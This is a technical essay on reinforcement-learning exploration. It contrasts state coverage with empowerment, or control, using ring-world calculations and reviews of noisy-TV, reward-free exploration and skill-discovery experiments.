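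Something like the random mover has appeared in evaluations of language models. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) estimates how much information a single action carries about a later state, averaged over the states the agent encounters. The paper tests three sizes of Qwen2.5 on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent does customer-service work by calling software tools.

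In the airline tasks, where the models solved about 30% of cases, both performance and the estimate rose with model size, the estimate going from 0.59 to 0.71 to 0.74. In the retail tasks, where they solved only 3–7%, the estimate fell with model size. The smaller models invented many different invalid tool calls, which produced many different error messages, so the action was highly informative about what came next. Song and colleagues conclude that the score in the retail tasks reflected varied output rather than control relevant to the task.

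The same reversal occurs on the ring. The courier's first action after a call carries 1.41 bits about its next cell, because it steps right for four of the numbers, left for three and stays put for one. The random mover's action carries 1.58 bits, so a one-step measure based on raw actions ranks the random mover above the courier. In the benchmark, the natural label would be the goal in the model's prompt, but the estimator never uses it.

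Measuring coverage instead would not have helped. Across the six combinations of model and task domain, the rank correlation with performance was 0.71 for the empowerment estimate and −0.71 for the entropy of visited states. Six points are too few to estimate either correlation precisely, but the smaller models' errors clearly inflated their coverage too.

### A ring that obeys half the time

The random mover and the drifter are the two ends of a scale. Between them are agents whose legs work some of the time. Suppose that at each step, with probability one half, the wind replaces the agent's chosen move with one drawn evenly from the three. As on the icy grid, a replacement can match the choice, so the agent makes its intended move with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac13 = \tfrac23$ and each of the others with probability $\tfrac16$. One-step control falls to

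$$\log_2 3 - H\!\left(\tfrac23,\tfrac16,\tfrac16\right) = 1.585 - 1.252 = \tfrac13 \text{ bit}.$$

Half the moves still succeed, but about four-fifths of the control is lost because an observer who sees the agent move can't tell whether it chose to.

If an agent acts at random, the wind replaces one uniformly random move with another. Each step is still equally likely to move the agent left, leave it in place or move it right, so the distribution of state visits doesn't change.

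| Share of moves the wind replaces | Most one-step control | Coverage when acting at random |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.58 bits | 3 bits |
| A quarter | 0.77 bits | 3 bits |
| Half | 0.33 bits | 3 bits |
| Three quarters | 0.08 bits | 3 bits |
| All | 0 bits | 3 bits |

Ji and colleagues vary the same property, which they call commitment, in a world with a central cell and four exits. When commitment is low, the agent leaves by each exit about equally often, whatever actions it takes.

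An agent that watches its position can recover some of the lost control. Suppose the wind replaces half the moves, and the courier keeps heading for the same cell long after the call, correcting its course whenever the wind pushes it away. When it is directly opposite the cell, it tosses a coin to choose a direction. The courier spends 60% of its time in the named cell and another 30% in the two cells next to it, so the number provides 1.22 bits of information about the courier's position. Averaged over all eight numbers, its coverage is still 3 bits, of which 1.78 now come from the wind.

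### Many runs or one

All these coverage figures pool visits over a very long time or over many separate runs, and a single run can look quite different. Suppose each run starts in a random cell and lasts for eight positions. Pooled over many runs, both agents visit every cell equally often. Within a single run, the circler always visits every cell, but the random mover visits all eight only if its seven moves all go the same way round, which happens in 2 of 2,187 runs.

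Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, argue that the usual objective hides this difference. That objective takes the fraction of time an agent spends in each state during a run, averages these fractions over runs, and then computes the entropy. They instead compute the entropy of each run and then average. Because entropy is concave, their score can never exceed the usual one.

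In the paper's example, an agent starts between two rooms with just enough time to explore both. If its policy is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state, the agent can't remember which room it has already explored. The best it can do is choose a room with equal probability, explore it, return to the middle and choose again. Pooled over many runs, its visits are split evenly between the rooms. The paper describes the three possible outcomes (left room twice, right room twice, each room once) as equally likely, but two independent, even choices give probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. Half of the runs therefore miss a room. An agent with memory explores one room and then the other in every run.

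Mutti and colleagues prove that in every environment, some policy with memory and no randomness maximises the single-run score. If the best memoryless policy has to randomise, it scores strictly lower. Hazan and colleagues cite a lemma that a memoryless policy can match the visits of any mixture, but this applies only to pooled visits. In a numerical test with nine-step runs on a three-state version of the two rooms, the policy with memory followed an ideal route every time, while the memoryless one often didn't.

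Using memory takes a lot of computation, however, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the run. Mutti and colleagues prove that finding the best policy is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case. Remembering only the last few states takes less computation. In the three-state world, the last two are enough, but in River Swim, another small test world, any window shorter than the whole run gives worse results.

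For an agent that gets only one attempt, the single-run score is clearly the better measure of exploration. It is a poor guide to control, though, as the relation between the two scores shows. If $S$ is the agent's state at a moment picked evenly from the run, then

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}[d_h]\big) = \mathbb{E}\big[H(d_h)\big] + I(h;S).$$

The pooled score equals the single-run score plus the information the run gives about the state $S$. A command given once, at the start, can influence $S$ only through the run, so its control over $S$ can't exceed the gap between the two scores.

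| Agent on the ring, one command per run | Pooled coverage | Coverage within one very long run | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles forever | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Moves at random forever | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Rolls its own die once, goes to that cell and stays | 3 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Goes to the cell it is told and stays | 3 bits | 0 bits | 3 bits |

The only agent with any control has the lowest possible single-run coverage. Pooled coverage is at least an upper bound on control, and single-run coverage isn't even that. (The choice of a random moment matters here. An agent that tours both rooms could let a command decide which comes first. That would be a full bit of control over where it is at a known time, but none over where it is at a random one.)

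### A random draw that lasts for good

In the three-state world of Viteri and colleagues, the agent makes a single choice between TEST and RANDOM. The world has two versions, and the agent does not know which one it is in. TEST reveals the version because it leads to the left state in one and the right state in the other. RANDOM leads to either state with equal probability in both versions. The pooled score selects an agent that chooses RANDOM and then stays where it lands.

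Let $p$ be the probability that the agent chooses TEST. With discount factor $\gamma$, its visits put weight $1-\gamma$ on the starting state, $\gamma(1+p)/2$ on the state that TEST leads to and $\gamma(1-p)/2$ on the other. The entropy of these weights is

$$H_2(\gamma) + \gamma\,H_2\!\left(\frac{1+p}{2}\right),$$

where $H_2$ is again the entropy of a biased coin. The first term is the same for every policy. The second is largest when the two end states are equally likely, which requires $p=0$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that chooses TEST half the time scores 1.20 bits, between the 0.47 for always choosing it and the 1.37 for always choosing RANDOM. The ranking is the same for every discount factor between 0 and 1, so a more patient agent makes the same choice. Memory doesn't help either, because no later action moves the agent.

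After the random draw, the agent stays in one state forever, and its history has the same distribution in both versions of the world. It could therefore only guess where TEST would have led, and the guess would be wrong half the time, however long the agent runs.

The extra 0.9 bits appear only when many runs are pooled. In any single run, the agent sees only the start and one end state, whichever action it takes, so both actions score 0.47 bits. Scoring each run separately would remove the reward for choosing RANDOM, but it would give the agent no reason to choose TEST.

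Viteri and colleagues compute the entropy separately in each version of the world. Averaging the visits over both versions first, treating them as equally likely, would also produce a tie, because TEST too would appear to spread the agent evenly over the two end states. Every policy would then score 1.37 bits.

Choosing RANDOM also gives up some control. In either version, an agent could use its one move to send a signal, because TEST always leads to the same state while RANDOM leads there only half the time. This is a Z-channel like the shuffle button's, with an error rate of one half and a capacity of $\log_2 1.25 = 0.32$ bits. An agent that always chooses RANDOM sends no information. However, maximising empowerment does not always prevent an agent from missing evidence. In another of their environments, which is built around an alarm, it also leads the agent to skip the informative action.

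The result applies to the finished policy on a single run from the start. Viteri and colleagues note that the learning algorithm of Hazan and colleagues can return to the start many times during training. Such an algorithm would probably try TEST in some of those runs, and a designer who kept the training data could see where TEST leads, but the finished policy would still choose RANDOM.

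## What happened when coverage-seeking agents met noise

The calculations so far describe ideal agents that maximise a score exactly, but real agents learn from limited experience, and their rewards only estimate novelty or entropy. Researchers have tested several real agents with deliberately added noise. Some maximised prediction error and others maximised state entropy, and only the experiments on the second kind test a coverage score directly.

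### A television in a nine-room maze

The best-known experiment is of the first kind. Burda and colleagues trained agents in 54 environments, most of them video games, rewarding them for errors in predicting the next observation. They did not notice the noisy-TV problem in the games, so they built a maze to look for it. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and could step forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. Reaching the goal earned it one point on top of the prediction-error reward. Agents trained on the goal reward alone never found the goal, while agents trained on both rewards typically learned to reach it every time.

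Then Burda and colleagues added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently in long runs.

The agents encoded the images before predicting them, using either a fixed random network or a network trained to infer the agent's action from the images before and after it. The trained network should ignore anything the agent doesn't affect. This doesn't help when the agent has a remote control for a television, because the network has to register that the picture changed to infer that the agent changed the channel.

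The experiment shows that noise can hinder an agent that seeks prediction errors, even if the agent is also rewarded for reaching the goal. This is only indirect evidence about coverage, because the agent's reward did not depend on how evenly it visited states.

### Static over Atari games

Three years later, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested state entropy directly. In *Dynamic Bottleneck for Robust Self-Supervised Exploration*, they compared their own exploration method with RE3, which rewards an agent for states that lie far from their nearest neighbours among the states it has visited. Averaging these distances over many states gives an estimate of state entropy. RE3 normally adds this bonus to the game's reward, but Bai and colleagues re-implemented it without the game reward and used the game score only for evaluation.

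RE3 did reasonably well on ordinary Atari games, but its scores fell significantly when Bai and colleagues covered parts of the screen with boxes of random static. They suggest that the static raised the entropy of the states and so misled the agent. ICM, the prediction-error agent they tested, also did worse with the boxes in most games.

Higher entropy alone would not mislead an ideal agent, however. The boxes appear whatever the agent does, so they leave the ranking of policies unchanged, as does the television that runs all the time. The problem is probably in how the agent estimates entropy. If static makes every frame look far from every other frame, the distances no longer distinguish a new part of the game from an old one, and the noise hides new areas from the agent more than it attracts the agent.

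The boxes can also hide things the agent needs to see. In Breakout, they often cover the ball, and even Bai and colleagues' method failed there. Some of RE3's loss may therefore have come from poor visibility, which would hurt any agent, whatever its reward.

Another test used "sticky actions", where the game ignores the agent's choice a quarter of the time and repeats its previous action. RE3 still performed well under this noise, while ICM's scores dropped significantly. A likely reason is that sticky actions make the next frame harder to predict, which creates prediction errors everywhere, but they don't produce new kinds of frame.

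Sticky actions do reduce control. An agent that chooses evenly among four actions has 2 bits of control over which action the game carries out. With sticky actions it has 1.27 bits, if its previous action is known. RE3's scores barely changed when it lost about a third of its one-step control, perhaps because an agent can make up for a repeated action over the next few steps.

### Seven methods and a distractor the agent can trigger

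The largest comparison, *CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026), tested seven exploration methods on twelve tasks, with five training runs for each combination (420 in total). All the agents used DreamerV2 and differed only in their intrinsic reward. DreamerV2 learns a model of its world from images and trains its policy on imagined runs of 15 steps.

The agents never received a task reward. In the six tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of grid worlds with doors, keys and boxes, the experimenters counted how often an agent happened to solve the task. In the other six, with simulated robots, they measured coverage, such as the share of a maze's cells that a four-legged robot had visited.

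Five of the twelve tasks were noisy versions of others. In two of the three noisy MiniGrid tasks, the visible floor took on new random colours whenever the agent used its "drop" action. In the third, the same action randomly changed the colour of an orb. In the robot maze, the walls changed colour whenever one component of the robot's action exceeded a threshold. As with the shuffle button, the agent controls when the picture changes but not what appears.

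(Joseph and colleagues describe the drop action as irrelevant to the MiniGrid tasks. This seems wrong for KeyCorridor, where the agent unlocks a door with a key and then picks up an object behind it. A MiniGrid agent can carry only one thing, so it has to drop the key first.)

APT is the method that most directly seeks coverage. Like RE3, it estimates state entropy from distances to nearest neighbours, here in the world model's internal description of the state. On the clean version of ObstructedMaze, where boxes hide the keys and balls block the doors, APT had the most successes of the seven methods, about twice as many as CIG, the paper's own method. With the distractor, APT's successes fell to nearly zero.

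| Method | What it rewards | Noisy MiniGrid tasks | Noisy robot maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| APT | Distance from other visited states (state entropy) | Near zero successes | Stalls near the start |
| RND | Error in predicting a fixed random network's output | Near zero successes | Stalls near the start |
| ICM | Error in predicting the next observation's features | Near zero successes | Stalls near the start |
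| E3B | Novelty within the current episode | Near zero successes | Stalls near the start |
| Plan2Explore | Disagreement among five predictors | Keeps succeeding | Loses some coverage |
| E3B × Plan2Explore | Product of the two rewards | Near zero successes | Loses some coverage |
| CIG | Disagreement that earlier steps don't already account for | Most successes | Keeps nearly all its coverage |

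The two methods that kept succeeding in MiniGrid both reward disagreement among predictors. For pure noise, this disagreement fades as the predictors converge on the same average. Methods based on prediction error and methods based on state entropy both failed, so the choice between them made little difference on these tasks.

The noise did less damage in a puzzle with nine buttons, where the robot arm changed colour whenever it pressed the centre button. APT and ICM lost a moderate amount of coverage, RND kept most of its coverage, and the product of E3B and Plan2Explore covered more than it did without noise. Joseph and colleagues have no clear explanation for the improvement. One difference from the other tasks is that pressing the centre button is itself a move in the puzzle, so an agent drawn to the colours at least learns to press a button.

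APT also struggled without noise, never getting beyond the area around the start of the clean robot maze. Its reward is based on spread in the model's internal representation, whereas the experimenters measured coverage by counting maze cells. A four-legged robot can take up many postures without leaving its cell, which may have been enough to earn the reward.

Adamczyk and colleagues acknowledge that their maximum-entropy method is "not well-suited" to noisy-TV problems, which they say may need a reward based more on information. The method currently requires a deterministic world, and they tested it in grid worlds without outside noise. They mention a possible extension to random worlds. This would let the method compute the correct visit frequencies there, but states that differ only by chance would still count toward the entropy.

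### High visit entropy, few successes

To test whether the successful agents simply covered more ground, Joseph and colleagues computed the entropy of each MiniGrid agent's visits, which measures how evenly the agent spread them over the grid cells within an episode. They averaged this entropy over the last tenth of training and compared it with the agent's total number of successes.

APT and E3B had the highest entropy. E3B's entropy was at or near the top in five of the six tasks, but its successes were among the lowest in all of them. APT's high entropy came with a clear advantage only on clean ObstructedMaze, where the agent must reach many objects scattered around the grid. CIG had lower entropy than both on every task and more successes on most. It also clearly beat Plan2Explore, with only slightly higher entropy.

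The sharpest contrast is on the noisy ObstructedMaze. APT still had the highest visit entropy of any method there, about 2.75, but almost no successes. (This is equivalent to spreading visits evenly over about 16 cells if the unit is nats, or 7 if it is bits.)

Joseph and colleagues say that distractor states used up the extra coverage. But this entropy is calculated only from the agent's position, so new floor colours can't raise it, and the agent must have moved around. It could have wandered among the cells near the start while triggering new colours, much as the random mover on the ring visits every cell without heading for any. That would explain both the high entropy and the lack of success, but the published comparison doesn't include the routes needed to check it.

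The entropy here is also the single-run kind, which, as the ring showed, doesn't even set an upper limit on control.

### Ten times as many button flips

In the nine-button puzzle, pressing a button switches it and its direct neighbours on or off, and the buttons have $2^9 = 512$ possible configurations. In the clean version, CIG and APT visited a similar share of these configurations, but APT flipped buttons about ten times as often.

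Comparing planned and random button presses helps to interpret the factor of ten. In this puzzle, an agent can reach any configuration by choosing which of the nine buttons to press an odd number of times. A planned route can therefore visit all 512 configurations in 511 presses, without repeats. An agent that presses buttons at random often revisits configurations, so it needs around 4,000 presses to see them all, about eight times as many.

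So APT's excess is about as large as one would expect from an agent that presses buttons with little regard for where they lead. This doesn't prove that APT did so, because the puzzle resets after every 1,000 steps and neither agent necessarily followed anything close to an ideal route. But it fits Joseph and colleagues' description of APT as pressing buttons indiscriminately.

The final coverage figures don't show this difference because, in a small world, an agent can make up for a lack of direction by taking many actions. This becomes impractical in a larger world. With 25 independent buttons, there would be more than 33 million configurations, and an agent pressing at random would need hundreds of millions of presses to see them all.

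The count shows how efficiently each agent found new configurations, which is a different ability from controlling the buttons. Flipping more buttons therefore isn't a sign of less control over them. APT had plainly learned to operate the buttons, and it might have been able to produce a particular configuration if asked.

### When higher coverage is the sign of distraction

Distraction showed up as a lower score in most of these tests, but as higher coverage in an experiment from *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

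The agent under study, SGCRL, tries to reach a single distant goal without any reward along the way. It heads for states whose learned description resembles the goal's. When it visits a region and doesn't find the goal, those states' descriptions become less like the goal's, and the agent moves on. The comparison agent, PPO+RND, combines a standard learning algorithm with the RND novelty bonus. It also received a reward for reaching the goal, with twice the weight of the bonus.

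Both agents explored a maze of four rooms, divided into an 11-by-11 grid for measuring coverage. The "television" was a number added to the agent's state. It took a new random value between 0 and 11 at every step in the bottom-left room and was zero everywhere else. The agent could not influence the value.

Splitting the number into 11 intervals enlarges the state space from 121 cells to 371. The totals imply that the television room has 25 positions, which now make up $25 \times 11 = 275$ cells, while the other 96 positions are still one cell each. Nearly three quarters of all cells are therefore in the television room, where the 11 cells at each position differ only in the random number.

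| World | Cells | Coverage, SGCRL | Coverage, PPO+RND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary maze | 121 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Random number in one room | 371 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Extra dimension the agent can move along | 1,331 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

In the ordinary maze, SGCRL covered slightly more than PPO+RND. But with the random number added, PPO+RND covered 0.91 of the enlarged space after 300,000 steps, while SGCRL covered only 0.36.

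An agent that stood on every position in the maze once would see only one random value at each position in the television room. It would visit 121 of the 371 cells, for a coverage of 0.33. Coverage can rise above that only through repeated visits to positions in that room, and seeing all 11 intervals at one position takes 33 steps there on average. PPO+RND reached 0.91, so it must have visited at least 242 of the room's 275 cells.

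The time the agents spent there points the same way. PPO+RND spent roughly two to four times as much of each episode in the television room as SGCRL did, and it kept doing so after it had found the goal. (An exact maximiser of observation entropy would spend about 74% of its time there, by the formula for the television in the maze.)

Task success hardly revealed the distraction. Without the noise, SGCRL reached the goal in 98% of cases and PPO+RND in 90%. The noise lowered these rates by about 8% and 11%, respectively, so someone who looked only at success would have concluded that the two agents coped about equally well. The distracted agent had the higher coverage score, so ranking the agents by coverage alone would have favored it.

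Bastankhah and colleagues also ran a version in which the extra number was a third dimension that the agent could move along freely. PPO+RND again covered more, 0.65 against 0.40, a difference of about 330 cells. They count this extra coverage as wasted effort too, because the start and the goal both lie at zero in the third dimension.

That judgement seems right for an agent with a known goal. For an agent exploring without a task, the two cases are very different, although the same kind of score, the share of cells visited, rewards both. The agent cannot select the random number, so the number adds no control. Moving along the third dimension lets the agent choose among 11 levels, which is worth up to $\log_2 11 = 3.46$ bits, and a later task might well need that choice.

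This also limits what we can infer about reward-free exploration from SGCRL's resistance to noise. The agent could neglect places that did not resemble its goal because it knew that goal from the start. An agent that doesn't yet know its task can't choose what to neglect in this way.

### Measuring control would need a command

None of these experiments measured how reliably an agent could bring about a chosen outcome. Burda and colleagues counted rewards at the goal, Bai and colleagues recorded game scores, and the other two tests combined success with coverage.

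Success is a better measure of control than coverage is, because random action will rarely fetch a key, open a door and pick up the object behind it. But in the CIG study, Joseph and colleagues counted successes that happened during exploration, without telling the agent to pursue them. They chose this count because frequent successes give a later learner something to build on. A high count means that the agent often reaches one particular outcome, but it may not be able to produce a different one on request.

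Effective empowerment was zero for all seven methods. Each trained a single policy with no skill label, so no command could carry information about the final state. All their coverage therefore belongs to the remainder, even for the agents that resisted the noise. Potential empowerment doesn't help compare them either, because it was the same for every method.

Game scores are an even less reliable guide to an agent's control. In the Atari tests of Burda and colleagues, agents that sought prediction errors outscored random action in only 70 to 75% of the games, depending on how they encoded the images. Burda and colleagues caution that a game's reward may have little to do with how an agent explores. If an agent's score falls after someone adds noise, the agent may have lost control, or it may just be controlling something the game doesn't reward.

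SGCRL comes closest to allowing a proper test, because its policy takes a goal as an input. The noisy-TV experiment always gave it the same goal, but an experimenter could draw goals at random from the whole maze, let the trained agent run, and calculate how many bits of information the goal gives about the agent's final position. For goals in the television room, the result should reflect the choice among the 25 positions but not among the 11 random values, since no policy can select a value that changes at every step.

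Testing control for the methods in the CIG comparison would require an extra step. After exploration, an experimenter could train a goal-reaching policy on each method's data and give every policy the same commands. This would show whether an agent that spent its time changing the floor's colour had still collected enough experience to learn to open a door on command.

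## When coverage leads to control, and when control comes without coverage

The best argument for coverage is that an agent can only learn to reach places that appear in its data. An explorer that doesn't steer toward any goal may still collect the data another agent needs to learn to reach the goals it is given. The random mover on the ring doesn't aim for any cell, but its records include the result of each move in every cell, and a planner could use them to work out the courier's routes.

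### How much data is enough

Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, proved how much exploration such a planner needs. They split learning into two phases. In the first, the agent acts in episodes of $H$ steps and sees no reward. In the second, it receives a reward function with values between 0 and 1 at each step, and must compute a good policy from the data it has already collected, without acting again.

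Some states are so hard to reach that no explorer could collect much data about them. Jin and colleagues therefore call a state $s$ at step $h$ $\delta$-significant if some policy has at least probability $\delta$ of being there:

$$\max_\pi P^\pi_h(s) \ge \delta.$$

Ignoring the other states loses little reward. With $S$ states and $H$ steps, there are at most $SH$ insignificant state-step pairs. Any policy reaches each pair with probability below $\delta$, and each visit affects at most $H$ units of reward. If $\delta = \epsilon/(2SH^2)$, the total loss is below $SH\cdot\delta\cdot H = \epsilon/2$.

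For the significant states, the data must satisfy

$$\max_{a,\pi}\frac{P^\pi_h(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)} \le 2SAH,$$

where $A$ is the number of actions and $\mu_h(s,a)$ is how often the explorer takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. The explorer must visit each state at no less than a fixed fraction of the best policy's rate. A state that the best policy reaches one time in a thousand needs only a thousandth as many visits as one it can always reach.

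To collect such data, Jin and colleagues set a temporary reward for being in each state at each step and learn policies that earn it. Once these policies reach their target, they act at random so that every action gets tried. The explorer runs policies drawn at random from the whole collection, counts the transitions, and passes the counts to a planner. This explorer already has some control, because it has learned policies for reaching each significant state.

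The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the agent can find a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best possible for every reward function. Leaving out logarithms and lower-order terms, the number of episodes grows as $H^5S^2A/\epsilon^2$, so twice as many states require four times as many episodes. Jin and colleagues also prove that every method needs at least on the order of $H^2S^2A/\epsilon^2$ episodes. An agent that knows its reward in advance needs only about $H^2SA/\epsilon^2$, so preparing for all rewards adds a factor of $S$.

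That factor matters in practice. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) calls the bound potentially "unacceptably large" for big state spaces. It replaces the number of states with the number of features, $d$. Its algorithm needs about $d^3H^6/\epsilon^2$ episodes if the environment is linear in those features. If the optimal values are linear but the environment is not, the number of episodes needed becomes exponential.

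### Turning the data into control

To get control from the data, give the planner one reward for each destination, such as "be in cell 5 at the end". It returns one policy per destination, and the destination serves as the skill label. Suppose the agent could reach any of $K$ states with certainty and the planned policies miss their targets in a fraction $e$ of runs. By Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory,

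$$I(Z;S) \ge \log_2 K - H_2(e) - e\log_2(K-1).$$

On the eight-cell ring, a 5% miss rate leaves at least 2.57 of the 3 bits.

The random mover's data is good enough for this. It reaches the opposite cell in four moves with probability $2/81$, and it then takes each action a third of the time. The courier can always get there, so the ratio in the theorem's condition is 121.5, which is below the limit of $2\cdot 8\cdot 3\cdot 5 = 240$. But random movement stops working in larger worlds. On a ring of 40 cells, the opposite cell is 20 moves away, and the random mover gets there in 20 moves only about once in 1.7 billion runs, so the ratio far exceeds its limit of 5,040.

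The drifter's data satisfies the condition on a ring of any size, because no policy reaches any cell more often than the wind does. The planner can then find a near-optimal policy for every reward, but that policy gives the agent no control, since all policies are equally good. Good data lets an agent turn potential empowerment into effective empowerment, but it can't increase the potential empowerment, which depends on the environment.

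### Why high entropy is not the same condition

The theorem's condition compares the explorer's visits with what the best policy could achieve. Visitation entropy depends only on the explorer's own visits, so an explorer that maximizes it can neglect a reachable state.

Suppose an agent chooses once between two actions, ROAM and VAULT. ROAM leaves it in a hall half the time and otherwise sends it to one of ten rooms at random. VAULT leaves it in the hall nine times in ten and otherwise sends it to a vault. If the agent picks VAULT with probability $p$, it ends in the vault with probability $p/10$, in the hall with probability $0.5+0.4p$, and in each room with probability $(1-p)/20$. Setting the derivative of the final state's entropy to zero gives $p \approx 1/20{,}000$. An agent that maximizes entropy therefore reaches the vault about once in 200,000 runs, although it could reach it once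 in ten by always picking VAULT.

VAULT scores badly because it usually leads to the hall, which the agent visits often anyway. Jin and colleagues' condition would require the explorer to try each action in the vault about once in 1,000 runs.

Jin and colleagues remark that an exact maximiser of Hazan and colleagues' objective has a coverage property similar to their own. Judging by the vault, this seems too strong for plain entropy. Jin and colleagues also note that Hazan and colleagues' algorithm finds only an approximate maximum, and that the number of samples needed to make it accurate enough for planning would grow as $S^5$.

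### Asking for broad goals and reliable arrival

Planning after exploration is one way to get control from coverage. Another is to train for both at once. Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *Skew-Fit*, point out that a policy trained only for state entropy gives a user no way to ask for a particular state. They add a goal $G$ as the label and maximise

$$H(S) - H(S|G) = I(S;G) = H(G) - H(G|S).$$

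On the right, $H(G)$ is high when the goals are varied. $H(G|S)$ is the uncertainty about the goal for someone who sees only where the agent ended up, and it is zero if the agent always reaches its goal.

Setting varied goals is hard for a robot that sees camera images, because it doesn't know in advance which images are possible. Skew-Fit uses states the agent has visited as goals, but favours rare ones. It fits a model $q$ to the visited states, weights each state by $q(s)^\alpha$ with $\alpha$ between −1 and 0, and fits a new model to the weighted states. The agent pursues goals drawn from that model, and the process repeats. Suppose a door is closed in 90% of the visited states and open in 10%. With $\alpha=-0.5$, the next goals are 75% closed and 25% open. With $\alpha=-1$, they are split evenly.

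Pong and colleagues prove that the goals become uniformly distributed over the possible states under certain conditions. One condition is that the states the agent reaches are at least as varied as its goals. Without this condition, the agent could ignore the goals and stay where it is.

The Skew-Fit paper tested its method by giving trained agents goals to reach, which comes close to measuring control directly. In three simulated robot-arm tasks, it sampled goal images uniformly from the valid states and measured how far from the goal the agent finished. Skew-Fit did better than the earlier methods, including the one by Hazan and colleagues. On a real robot, Skew-Fit learned to open a door to a requested angle with 95% success after about five and a half hours of practice without any task reward. After five hours, the same learner without the skewed goals had only started to open the door.

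Outside noise would be a problem for Skew-Fit, because it trains the two terms separately and the step that spreads the goals doesn't check whether the agent can reach them. With the television that changes by itself, it would collect all 256 pictures as goals. $H(G)$ would rise to 8 bits, but so would $H(G|S)$, leaving no control. According to *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023), goal-reaching in a hand-chosen goal space gives a loose lower bound on empowerment if the space is too small, because the agent learns too few skills, or too large, because many skills are redundant.

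### Measuring both terms in a noisy world

In *Latent-Predictive Empowerment*, Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2024) trained skills in environments where part of the state is always random. In one, an agent moves around a plane with four separate rooms. After every action, the environment moves it to the corresponding point in a randomly chosen room. A skill can therefore control the agent's position within a room, but not which room it is in. If the rooms are equally likely, the random choice of room adds 2 bits to coverage and nothing to control.

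Each skill is a fixed list of actions, as in the original definition of empowerment. The training objective counts how many distinguishable lists the skills use and subtracts a penalty when different lists lead to the same final states. The agent only has to predict a compact summary of the final state, so it doesn't need a full simulator of the noise.

| World | What a skill can choose | What stays random | Control |
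|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | Position within the room | Which room | 9.4 bits |
| Four rooms with an object | Positions of agent and object | Which room | 12.4 bits |
| Coloured grid | Position on the grid | Every background colour | 6.1 bits |
| Coloured grid with an object | Positions of agent and object | Every background colour | 9.4 bits |

(The paper gives these figures in nats. They are estimates from below.)

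In the coloured grid, the third figure can be checked against a known limit. The agent is a 2-by-2 block that starts in the centre of a 12-by-12 image and makes five moves of up to one square in each direction. It can reach $11\times 11 = 121$ positions, so the limit is $\log_2 121 \approx 6.9$ bits. The learned skills come close to this, even though the whole background changes at every step.

Levy and colleagues also plotted the two parts of control separately. For $H(S)$, they ran 1,000 random skills and marked where each one ended. The marks covered the reachable space almost evenly, though random movement alone could have produced the same plot. For $H(S|Z)$, they ran each of four skills several times. In the four rooms, each skill kept ending at about the same point within whichever room it landed in. An agent that tried to learn a full simulator instead reached 2.6 bits in the four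 rooms with an object and 0 bits on the coloured grid without an object.

A fixed list of actions can't correct for noise along the way, so the method measures control only over short periods. These skills lasted five actions.

### Ten distinct skills in one room

Skills can also be distinct without covering much of the state space. *Explore, Discover and Learn* reports this problem in earlier skill-learning methods. In a maze of rooms joined by narrow passages, agents learned ten skills each, and most of these skills only visited different parts of the first room. These skills went no farther than an untrained, random policy.

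Ten skills that each keep the agent in a different spot in the first room already reach the limit for ten labels, $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits, so the agent gains nothing by leaving.

The training reward also discourages exploration before the agent gets that far. In a typical method, a classifier guesses the skill from the state, and the agent's reward for skill $z$ in state $s$ is

$$r = \log_2 q(z|s) + \log_2 10,$$

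where $q(z|s)$ is the probability the classifier gives to the correct skill. In a familiar state that only one skill visits, $q$ is close to 1 and the reward is 3.32 bits. In a state that no skill has visited, the classifier has nothing to go on. If it gives each skill a probability of one tenth, the reward is zero. The agent therefore loses reward by entering a new room, even if it could eventually learn many more skills there.

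This derivation assumes perfect estimates, but real classifiers extrapolate. In one tested method, some skills had their highest reward in a part of the maze the agent had never visited, yet the agent still rarely left the first room.

The shortfall comes from using few labels and from estimating the reward only in states the agent has visited. It is not a flaw in potential empowerment, which is defined over every possible set of skills.

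*Explore, Discover and Learn* solves the problem by putting coverage first. It gathers states from across the maze, groups them into skills, and then trains a policy to reach each group. An exploration algorithm gathered the states successfully in a simple maze but failed in the maze with narrow passages, where the experimenters had to supply the states themselves.

### Adding distance to distinctness

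Later methods reward skills that cover large distances between states. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2022) measures this distance in a straight line. *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) gives more weight to state changes that are hard to achieve, because an agent can often cover straight-line distance with trivial behaviour.

Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, measure distance by the smallest number of steps between two states. Their method learns a map $\phi$ that places states in a small space, with neighbouring states at most one unit apart. Each skill $z$ is a direction in that space, and each step earns $(\phi(s')-\phi(s))\cdot z$. Over a whole run, these rewards add up to

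$$\big(\phi(s_T)-\phi(s_0)\big)\cdot z,$$

so an agent that stands in a corner stops earning. To score highly, it has to end up many steps from where it started. Park and colleagues report that METRA was the first method to discover varied ways of moving for simulated four-legged and humanoid robots from images alone. They also found that methods seeking only coverage failed to cover the space even for a simpler four-legged robot. One possible reason is that such methods keep finding new joint angles without going anywhere.

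Ten distinct skills carry the same information whether they end a metre apart or a kilometre apart. Rewarding distance changes which ten skills the agent learns, and widely separated ones are probably more useful for later tasks. However, *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) notes that this reward also produces skills that move as fast as possible, which may be undesirable on a real robot.

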